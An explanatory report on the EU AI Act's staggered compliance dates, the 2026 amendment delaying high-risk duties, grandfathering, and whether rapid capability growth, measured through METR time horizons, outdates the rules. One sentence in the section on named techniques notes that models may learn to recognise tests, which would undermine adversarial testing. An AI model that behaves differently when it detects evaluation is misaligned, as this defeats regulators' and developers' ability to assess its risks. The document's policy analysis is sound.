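# Can phased compliance timelines keep pace with rapid change in AI capability?

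## What phased compliance is and the dates AI law now sets

A phased compliance timeline is a schedule under which parts of one law start to apply on different dates. Legislators have long used such schedules for chemicals and medicines, and in the 2020s they began using them for artificial intelligence. The most elaborate schedule is in the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI whose duties begin in steps between 2025 and 2028. US states that regulate AI developers have mostly given them less notice.

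The technology kept changing while the EU wrote the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Act uses that term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These include the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawyers, regulators and AI researchers now disagree about whether a schedule that runs for years leaves the rules for frontier AI out of date by the time they apply.

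### One duty, four dates

If a company released one frontier model in June 2025 and another in September 2025, its obligations under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models depend on four dates, which fall almost exactly a year apart.

The Act became part of EU law when it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the company did not have to do anything yet. The date of application, the day from which companies must obey a duty, was 2 August 2025. Lawyers call the time between those two dates the transition period. The September model appeared after that period ended, so the company had to meet its duties for that model from the day it appeared.

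Enforcement started on 2 August 2026. For the year before that, the duties applied but the European Commission could not penalise breaches, an arrangement called an enforcement grace period. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says that during that year providers of the most advanced models already had to notify it when they knew they were developing one, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks the model posed. Most of the relevant providers signed a voluntary code of practice on how to do so.

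The June model was on the market before the date of application, and the European Commission gives such models until 2 August 2027 to comply. Exempting existing products from new duties, or giving them longer to comply, is called grandfathering. The Commission can enforce the duties against both of the company's models only from that fourth date, three years after the Act entered into force. The final year before then may matter little for frontier AI, since a developer that replaces its models every few months will still offer few from before August 2025.

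EU texts sometimes also use "grace period" to mean grandfathering, which can cause confusion. A company that ignores its duties during an enforcement grace period is breaking the law without being penalized, while a company with a grandfathered product is not breaking the law.

Legislators stagger duties mainly to allow time for companies to adapt their products and for governments to set up the authorities that will supervise them. The European Commission has also said that staggering lets officials learn from the first rules before the later ones start, which it thinks is especially important for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

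### The AI Act's calendar before and after the 2026 amendment

The Act's original calendar lasted until the summer of 2026, when the European Union amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council adopted its decision on 29 June, and their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the largest group of duties would have started to apply. Legislators had shortened the usual wait after publication to three days so that the regulation would take effect before those duties did.

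The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists eight dates. The right-hand column of the table gives the earlier position, which mostly follows from the original text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*.

| Date | What starts under the amended Act | Before the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | Same |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, a duty concerning staff's AI literacy, and bans on eight practices such as social scoring | Same |
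| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models; EU governance bodies; deadline for member states to name authorities and pass laws on penalties | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties and support for innovation; enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, bans, transparency and AI literacy | Same date, but with the duties on listed high-risk uses and the deadline for national test environments as well |
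| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; duty to mark synthetic content extends to generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | No such ban; marking duty due from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in operation; duties extend to general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Sandboxes due a year earlier, on 2 August 2026; same date for the older general-purpose models; duties on high-risk AI in regulated products started on this day and completed the roll-out |
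| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 |

By early December 2026 five of the eight dates had passed. The last two, which the postponement created, both concern high-risk AI. An AI system can be high-risk because of what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, as in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of both kinds will have to meet detailed requirements on data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The amendment delayed these requirements by sixteen months for the listed uses and by twelve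 for the products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The delay also enlarged the group of systems that may never have to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when its compliance date arrives must meet the requirements only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. A provider that has lawfully sold even one copy before the date can keep selling that type and model in the European Union as long as the design stays the same. Hiring tools that go on sale between August 2026 and December 2027 would have had to comply from their first day under the original schedule, but are now grandfathered. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but has no end date for those intended for private users. How much this matters will depend on how often providers redesign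 their software and what regulators accept as a significant change.

These delays do not apply to general-purpose models. Duties for those models start on 2 August 2025, except that the article on fines for their providers applies later. That clause is unchanged from 2024 in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page. The provider of a CV-sorting tool therefore has sixteen more months to comply, but the developer of the frontier model inside it has no extra time. Headlines about Europe delaying its AI rules are accurate for hiring, credit and medical products, but not for the models that most worry safety researchers.

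### The legal devices for keeping a rule current

Four terms come up throughout the debate on how to keep a staged law in step with its subject.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a legal rule applies to a model. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties on risk assessment. The threshold is a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure. The European Commission explains that the systemic-risk category is meant to hold the most advanced models at any point in time, so its membership may change as the state of the art advances. The threshold, however, does not change automatically. The Commission can also place a model in the category by individual decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according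 to the text of Article 51 on activeMind.legal.

A delegated act lets the Commission change limited parts of an EU law, such as the AI Act's compute threshold, without a new full legislative procedure. The Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend that time by another three. Most of the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts under the AI Act last for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

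A sunset clause has the opposite default, ending a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters hope the approaching date will force legislators to review a rule they would otherwise leave alone.

An event-based trigger starts a duty when a condition is met, rather than on a calendar date. The condition might be the publication of technical standards or a model reaching some measured capability. The Commission first proposed such a trigger for the high-risk duties, but the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The Act still contains an event-based trigger for grandfathered high-risk systems, which become subject to the duties when they are redesigned.

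### A late rule and an outdated rule

Scholars of law and technology use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The claim is about technology in general, not AI specifically. Once a legislature settles the text of a law, the technology keeps changing, and the gap between them grows until someone amends the law. A transition period widens that gap because companies do not have to comply until some time after the text is settled.

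According to European Sources Online, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council informally agreed on the text of the AI Act on 9 December 2023. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply about twenty months later, and the Commission could enforce them after about thirty-two months. The rules for AI used in hiring and credit will apply almost four years after the agreement, and those for AI in regulated products more than four and a half years after it. Legislators changed some of the text in 2026, including the definition of a safety component, but left most of the high-risk requirements as they were.

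Long intervals of this sort give rise to two different complaints, and people who invoke the pacing problem often run them together.

One complaint about phased compliance is that the rules come late. Under the original calendar, the provider of a CV-sorting program would have owed duties on data quality and human oversight by the spring of 2027, unless the program was already on the market in August 2026. Under the amended calendar, the provider owes none of these duties until December 2027, so an applicant whom the program rejects in the spring of 2027 lacks their protection. The delay does not make the requirements any less suitable for CV-sorting software, and they may still do all that their drafters intended once they apply.

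The other complaint is that the rule no longer fits what it regulates. The Act's eight original bans began to apply on schedule in February 2025, only six months after the Act entered into force. But by 2026 the European Union had concluded that "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption called for a ninth. Applications that turn ordinary photographs of real people into nude images had spread widely, and none of the eight bans explicitly covered them. Starting those bans a year earlier would not have closed this gap. Legislators had to add a new ban, and they allowed less than five months between signing it and applying it. The same regulation gave providers of high-risk systems a year or more of extra time.

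Rules are late because committees have not finished standards, governments have not set up authorities, or companies have not yet adapted. The remedies are an earlier date, or more money and staff for the people doing this preparation. Rules fit poorly when their wording fixes a number, a list or a definition while the field keeps changing. An earlier date helps less with this problem, because the technology goes on changing after the rule starts to apply. A power to revise the wording helps more, as does wording that needs less revision. The new ban has some wording of this second kind. Under it, whether a provider's safeguards against misuse are adequate depends partly on whether they match the state of the art, a standard that will rise without any action by the legislature.

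The remedies can also work against each other. Legislators who wait for better standards before applying a rule may get a rule that fits, but they get it late. Frequent revision keeps a rule current, but it gives companies a fair argument for more time, because the requirements they are preparing for may change before taking effect.

Any phased timeline for frontier AI therefore raises two questions, whether the rule comes too late and whether it still fits when it comes. For the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, the dates largely answer the first question. Developers have had to meet these duties for new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The answer to the second question depends on how much the models changed after December 2023, and on whether the parts of the Act that describe them, especially the compute threshold, changed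 too.

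## The argument that AI rules arrive outdated

The worry that a rule will be outdated by the time it applies is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. While a technology is young, society can change it cheaply, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers rely on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads, so a law based on that evidence would have focused on dust.

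A phased compliance timeline can make both halves of the dilemma worse. Legislators write the duties when they know least, and by the time companies have to comply, they have the most invested in their existing practices. Collingridge favoured choices that governments can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong, rather than waiting for better knowledge.

The American legal scholar Gary Marchant described the pacing problem in 2011 as a gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law. Marchant argued that statutes assume a stable technology, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust. Tekla Emborg applied this argument to the AI Act in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), published ten days after negotiators agreed on the text. Emborg noted that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half,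 and ChatGPT two months. Regulators used to have time to watch a product while few people used it, but now they have almost none.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks the direction of change is as much of a problem as its speed. In *A Moving Target*, he argues that EU legislators repeatedly wrote rules for the way developers were then building AI, and each time the developers moved on. The legislators first regulated AI systems by use, but developers turned to general-purpose models. The legislators then added a compute threshold and duties to fulfil before release, but developers turned to models that gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, and to products released in many small steps. Leicht thinks California's SB 1047, a bill that also relied on compute thresholds, would have had the same trouble if it had become law in 2024.

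Leicht doubts that legislators can write better rules by trying to anticipate how AI will develop. They can see who owns large clusters of chips, but the same chips serve many purposes, so nobody could have used them to predict the shift to reasoning models. They could instead wait for effects on jobs or growth, but a new method can raise capabilities so suddenly that these effects appear too late. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively, though transparency rules are worth having now. If this is right, earlier dates of application would not help much, because even a faster legislature would write its rules for the models it could see at the time.

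### What a promise of extra time does to preparation

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow made a different argument against transition periods in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). Governments often soften a change in the law by compensating those it hurts, exempting existing products or delaying its start. Kaplow compared this relief to insurance. A company that expects it has less reason to prepare for new laws, just as a factory owner with full fire insurance has less reason to buy sprinklers.

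Suppose that in 2023 a provider of hiring software can build in record-keeping and human oversight for €100,000, or add them later for €500,000. If the provider thinks there is a 50% chance that the law will require them, waiting has an expected cost of €250,000, so it builds them in immediately. If it expects the legislature to exempt software already on sale, waiting costs nothing. An expected delay has a similar but weaker effect, because it postpones the €500,000 cost and gives the provider time to retire the product first.

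The AI Act offers both kinds of relief, delay and grandfathering. The European Commission published its draft requirements for high-risk systems in 2021, so providers could see roughly what was coming. Those who prepared for August 2026 spent money early on compliance that their competitors could postpone, or avoid altogether for grandfathered designs. On Kaplow's reasoning, companies will also take the next deadline less seriously, though nobody has measured whether they do.

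Kaplow's argument assumes that companies can foresee a change in the rules and that the change is beneficial. It also assumes that companies can find out what compliance involves, which defenders of transition periods dispute. If Leicht is right that rules for frontier AI miss their target, a strong incentive to prepare for them leads companies to waste money. The argument is therefore most persuasive for duties that will still make sense when they take effect, such as keeping records of how software rejects job applicants.

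### What METR's time horizon measures

Collingridge, Marchant and Leicht all rely on AI changing quickly compared with the years that legislatures allow. The most widely cited measure of that pace is the 50% time horizon, which Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

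METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

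The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI works on it. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The tasks also come with clear instructions and an automatic check of success, so the human times are closer to those of a newly hired contractor than to those of an employee who knows the project.

The capability doubling time is how long a chosen measure of AI ability takes to double. METR first estimated that its time horizon measure doubled about every seven months. After METR added longer tasks in early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put growth since 2024 at roughly tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. METR published its newest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, using far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom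 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months on the earlier plot. Four months is a reasonable current figure, since METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

### How much growth fits into a transition period

A measure that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a transition period of T months. Over 24 months, that is about 11-fold if the doubling time is seven months and 64-fold if it is four months. The table applies the formula to the AI Act, counting from its entry into force in August 2024.

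| Date of application | Months since August 2024 | Growth if d = 7 | Growth if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: general-purpose models | 12 | 3-fold | 8-fold |
| August 2026: listed high-risk uses, original date | 24 | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| December 2027: listed high-risk uses, amended date | 40 | 53-fold | 1,024-fold |
| August 2028: high-risk AI in regulated products, amended date | 48 | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |

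At the faster rate, the sixteen months that legislators added in 2026 for hiring and credit multiply the growth by sixteen. Negotiators had also settled most of the text about eight months before the Act entered into force, which multiplies the growth by another four.

If task horizons doubled every four months from GPT-5's two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, they would reach about 290 hours (seven working weeks) by December 2027 and about 1,170 hours (more than half a working year) by August 2028.

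### Why the extrapolation may fail

The doubling time has changed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt put it at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Small differences in doubling time have large effects over long periods. Growth by December 2027 is about 545-fold if the true figure is 4.4 months instead of 4, and about 2,200-fold if it is 3.6 months.

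Much of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could increase spending on it quickly while it was a small share of their computing budget. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large. However, METR had seen no sign of slowing when it last explained why it fits an exponential curve, and recent forecasts have been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Five weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

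That estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that noise in the human task times could inflate the horizons of the best models. One correction would lower them by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

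Errors of this kind affect the doubling time less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, which depends only on the rate of growth. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

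Equal proportional increases in task length may also not reflect equal gains in ability, and a thousandfold longer time horizon does not make a model a thousand times as capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the AIs. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

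Progress may be slower outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, but models did poorly on some of its November tests. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

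Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that benchmarks bear little relation to real work. Naam compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours. The companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. A few months of data from one company are weak evidence of a growth rate, and the 26.7 hours was itself converted from scores on another index. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to attribute to details of method.

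A second measure, based on paid work, supports the case for rapid change. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, doubling roughly every three months. That pace cannot continue, because the score can double only once more before it nears 100%. Freelance projects also come with a clear brief, unlike much of the work inside a company. Still, the entire rise took place while providers of hiring software were waiting for their duties to begin.

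The factual premise therefore holds in a weaker form than the table suggests. The figure of 1,024 is a poor basis for planning. But even the slower doubling time gives about fiftyfold growth over the transition period for hiring software, and the evidence from paid work makes it hard to argue that the change is confined to coding tests.

### Which provisions this growth outdates

Rapid growth in capability does not make every rule obsolete. The AI Act bans social scoring, and the ban makes as much sense for a powerful model as for a weak one. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly that a well-designed and time-tested legal system rarely needs to change for new technology. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) is more moderate. It argues that technology-neutral rules with broad principles need no rewriting for each invention, but that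 AI-driven discrimination probably calls for some additional regulation. How well a provision ages depends largely on what its wording refers to.

Fixed numbers in a rule can become outdated quickly, depending on what they represent. The Act uses a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a proxy for capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that this worked while developers improved models mainly through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If developers instead improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers, it becomes more capable with no increase in training compute. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models doesn't have this problem, because it is set at 3% of worldwide annual turnover and so grows with the company.

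**Named techniques** tie a rule to the methods of its time. The Commission's 2021 draft defined AI through an annex of techniques, including machine learning and statistical approaches. The adopted Act instead defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs. But the Act still uses some technical terms. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This testing will be less useful if models learn to recognise tests or take on tasks too long for testers to check. But the Act requires it as one part of a wider evaluation, so providers can add better methods without an amendment. Caputo has a similar worry about the word "model", because the risk may increasingly come from agents and systems that developers build around models.

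**Lists of uses** become outdated mostly because they leave out new uses. Annex III lists eight areas, including employment and law enforcement, with particular uses under each. A CV-sorting program stays on the list however capable it becomes, as long as employers use it to sort CVs. But the high-risk duties don't cover a harmful new use in an unlisted area. Emborg describes how, during the negotiations, the Parliament wanted to let the Commission add whole areas, while the Commission's own proposal let it change only the uses within them. The adopted Act follows the narrower version. Software that does whatever its user asks is also awkward to classify, because classification depends on the use the provider intends.

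Thibault Schrepel, a law professor, uses this weakness to argue against relying on broad wording. He writes in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) that a definition that looks broad in 2025 may be irrelevant by 2027. The broad definitions in the 2021 draft did not help, because the draft sorted AI by area of use and general-purpose models did not fit into any one area.

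**Duties to follow the state of the art** can adjust without amendment as methods improve, but they cannot require methods that nobody has invented. Providers of high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and providers of models with systemic risk must use evaluation methods that reflect it. In the summer of 2026, METR's tasks could not reliably measure the best models, so a developer could have used one of the leading tests available and still learned little about how capable its model was. Such an open-ended standard also makes it harder for companies to predict what compliance will cost.

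**Powers to inspect** depend least on the technology. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and demand that providers reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. None of these powers refers to how a model works. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had more than 125 staff in July 2026, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it. The powers weaken if the office can no longer test the newest models competently, but the remedy is to hire people and buy computing power, which requires no change to the law.

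Most of the provisions in the AI Act that are at risk of becoming outdated decide which models and systems the law covers. When these provisions become outdated, the problem is easy to miss because a company that falls outside the threshold or list breaks no rule and has nothing to report.

### The draft that changed before adoption

Critics of the Act often cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, as proof that the law was obsolete before it became law. Risto Uuk, who leads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, sees the same history as a success. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) writes that people had noticed the problem more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

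The Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated uses of AI and did not address models that could serve thousands of them. The institute and others pointed this out in a public consultation that August. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment, and France developed the idea in 2022. By the end of that year the member states had agreed on some obligations for providers of general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the Parliament added a tiered regime for foundation models, its term for much the same thing. In December 2023 negotiators combined the two positions into the present structure, which sets basic duties for providers, with fewer for open-source providers and more for providers of models with systemic risk.

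The legislators also deliberately left detail out of the law. They told the AI Office to organise a code of practice. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Officials can revise the code without reopening the Act.

Uuk helped shape these provisions and so has reason to favor them, but the dates support Uuk's account, since member states were working on rules for general-purpose AI before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Uuk and Schrepel mostly agree on what happened, but Schrepel sees the need for a whole new layer as proof that the original design had failed, while Uuk sees the legislators' decision to add it as proof that the process worked.

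Both can be right, because the legislators were still working on a draft and could replace its basic design without asking any company to undo work. CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, noted that the Act was close to ready about a year before the final negotiations, just before ChatGPT appeared. If the EU had finished then, it would probably have adopted much weaker rules for the models that now matter most. Slow negotiation gave the EU a better text here, although people who invoke the pacing problem usually count it against legislatures.

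This answers critics who say the Act was obsolete on arrival, but not Leicht, whose last example is the shift to reasoning models, which became prominent after the EU had adopted the Act. After adoption, the EU could respond only through the code, the Commission's limited powers or a formal amendment. Uuk accepts that the regime's effectiveness will depend on how the Commission uses its enforcement powers.

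### What would settle the matter for a given duty

*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a multi-round survey of specialists on European AI policy, who reached no strong consensus on whether the EU AI Act's risk-based approach would prove future-proof. One called the Act's definitions too broad and ambiguous, while others thought this breadth would help it last.

Evidence about particular duties would be more useful than another forecast of capabilities. The 2026 amendment has accidentally made a comparison possible for hiring software. From December 2027, employers will be able to buy both tools that must meet the Act's requirements and older designs that need not. Researchers could give both kinds the same applications and compare how often each wrongly rejects people, and whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups. If the compliant tools do better, the requirements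 still work, however much AI has changed since 2023. Researchers would have to account for newer tools being better regardless of the rules, perhaps by also testing new tools from countries without such rules.

For frontier models, the best evidence would be the serious-incident reports that providers of models with systemic risk must now file, and incidents that become public in other ways. If many serious incidents involve models outside the systemic-risk category, the criteria for that category are out of date. If they involve models inside it whose providers completed the required tests and saw no warning, the testing requirements are out of date. If the tests showed the danger and the provider released the model anyway, the rule worked well enough but enforcement failed.

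## The argument that companies and regulators need the time

Defenders of long transition periods point out that after a law is published, people have work to do before anyone can comply with it. The AI Act, for example, requires the provider of a CV-sorting program to use sufficiently representative data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but it gives no figure for either. The provider's engineers need a figure, or at least a test they can run. In EU product law, they usually get it from a harmonised standard, a technical standard. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. A company can comply without a harmonised standard, but it must then persuade regulators that its own reading of "appropriate" is right, and regulators in different countries may disagree.

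Notified bodies, which are testing organisations designated by governments, must also examine many products containing high-risk AI, and some biometric systems, before they go on sale. A body that specialises in surgical equipment has to hire people who understand machine learning, and a government then has to approve it for the new task. Providers of hiring and credit software assess their own products, so a shortage of assessors is no reason to give them more time.

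Starting early can also waste money. If a provider spends €200,000 on a record-keeping system in 2025 and the standard that appears in 2027 requires a different one, it has to pay for a second system, an expense that a competitor that waited avoids. Kaplow's warning that relief discourages preparation applies only to the extent that a company can find out what to prepare for. A provider could tell from the 2021 draft that it would have to keep records, but not what the records should contain.

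### Protecting investments that companies have already made

In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell (2008) worked out when a government should let companies keep equipment that no longer meets the best standard. Suppose a factory installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, as the law required, and a better and cheaper one is now available. A new factory should install the better one, but the old factory would have to pay for a second scrubber, and society would gain only the difference in pollution between the two.

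In one of Shavell's numerical examples, a company has a safety device that keeps the risk of an accident at 7%. Regulators learn that an accident would cause $700,000 of harm. The best precaution against harm of that size costs $20,000 and lowers the risk to 5%. Replacing the device would prevent $14,000 of expected harm (2% of $700,000), which is less than the replacement costs, so the company should keep the old device. If regulators instead learn that the harm would be $900,000, the best precaution costs $22,000 and lowers the risk to 4%. Replacement would then prevent $27,000 of expected harm (3% of $900,000), so the company should switch.

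In general, the company should replace its old precaution when

(p₁ − p₂)h > c + t − s − m

where p₁ and p₂ are the risks with the old and new precautions, h is the harm from an accident and c is the cost of the new precaution. The other terms are the cost of disruption (t), the resale value of the old device (s) and the maintenance that the company no longer has to pay for (m). In the second example, a disruption cost of $8,000 would be enough to reverse the answer.

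Shavell thinks Kaplow's case against transition relief holds only where companies must pay for all the harm they cause. Such a company will itself weigh the cost of replacing old equipment against the harm this would prevent, and relief would distort its choice. Where the law prescribes precautions, as the AI Act does, the legislature has to weigh the two, and it should sometimes let companies keep the old equipment.

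Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, adds that companies can rarely insure against a change in the law, because such a change causes losses to many of them at once. Shavell concludes that legislatures should generally set new standards below the level that would otherwise be efficient. This supports making a rule milder more directly than it supports delaying it.

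Shavell's reasoning justifies some grandfathering under the AI Act, but less than the Act provides. Providers built most of today's hiring tools before any law prescribed their design in as much detail as the Act does, although data protection and anti-discrimination law already applied. A company with no precautions gets the full benefit of new ones. If the company in the first example had no device and a 10% risk of an accident, spending the same $20,000 would prevent $35,000 of expected harm, and only a disruption cost above $15,000 would justify an exemption.

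Shavell would also limit exemptions to durable precautions, such as equipment or staff training. A company pays for continuing effort each year and can change it at any time, so past effort is no reason for an exemption. Retraining a model on better data is a durable investment, while having someone review rejected applications is continuing effort. The Act exempts grandfathered systems from both kinds of requirement.

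The exemption for privately used systems also has no end date, a flaw Shavell criticises in American air pollution law. Power plants built before 1970 were exempt from the stricter standards for newer plants, and in 2008 many were still running and produced most of the air pollution from power generation. The case for exempting them had weakened as they became more expensive to maintain and pollution controls improved. AI methods improve much faster than pollution controls, so the case for exempting an old hiring tool should weaken sooner. The 2030 end date for systems intended for public authorities fits Shavell's advice better.

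Shavell's analysis partly supports ending an exemption when a provider redesigns its product, because a factory that has already stopped for renovation can install new equipment cheaply. But owners may then avoid useful renovations to keep their exemption. A software provider could likewise put off a redesign that would make its tool fairer, because it would then have to comply with the full set of duties.

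### How the EU came to move the high-risk dates

In May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the text of the Act, the Commission gave the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to write the harmonised standards. They missed that deadline, and then a second one in August 2025, which the Commission had set only in June. The first standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still under development, according to the European Parliament's research service. Under the first deadline, providers would have had about fifteen months to work with finished standards before August 2026, but none had been published by then.

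Governments were late too. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for market surveillance, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025), who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, considers this delay a bigger obstacle than the missing standards. She points out that standards are voluntary, while the law cannot work without national authorities to enforce it.

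The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. Armangau (2025) reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and members of the Parliament regretted the retreat from rules adopted only a year earlier. The Commission could have amended only the article on dates, which Caroli thought might take as little as a couple of months. Instead it put the new dates in a package with contested changes, including wider permission to process sensitive personal data. If negotiations had run past 2 August 2026, the original duties would have started and then perhaps stopped again a few months later. The amendment took effect just in time. It was meant partly to give companies legal certainty, but the proposal left them unsure for eight months which year their duties would begin.

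The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the legislators' reasons for the delay in its recitals, the explanatory opening paragraphs. The second recital says compliance was more burdensome than expected because standards and national systems for supervision and assessment were late. A later recital adds that keeping the August 2026 date would have put effective application of the rules at risk and could have raised costs by more than the benefit of keeping it.

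The recitals contain no estimate of those costs, or of the harm that the duties would have prevented in the meantime. The Commission had argued that it had no policy options it could meaningfully compare in an impact assessment. Caroli accepts that the Commission lacked both the time and the data to do one properly, but disputes its description of the amendments as merely technical.

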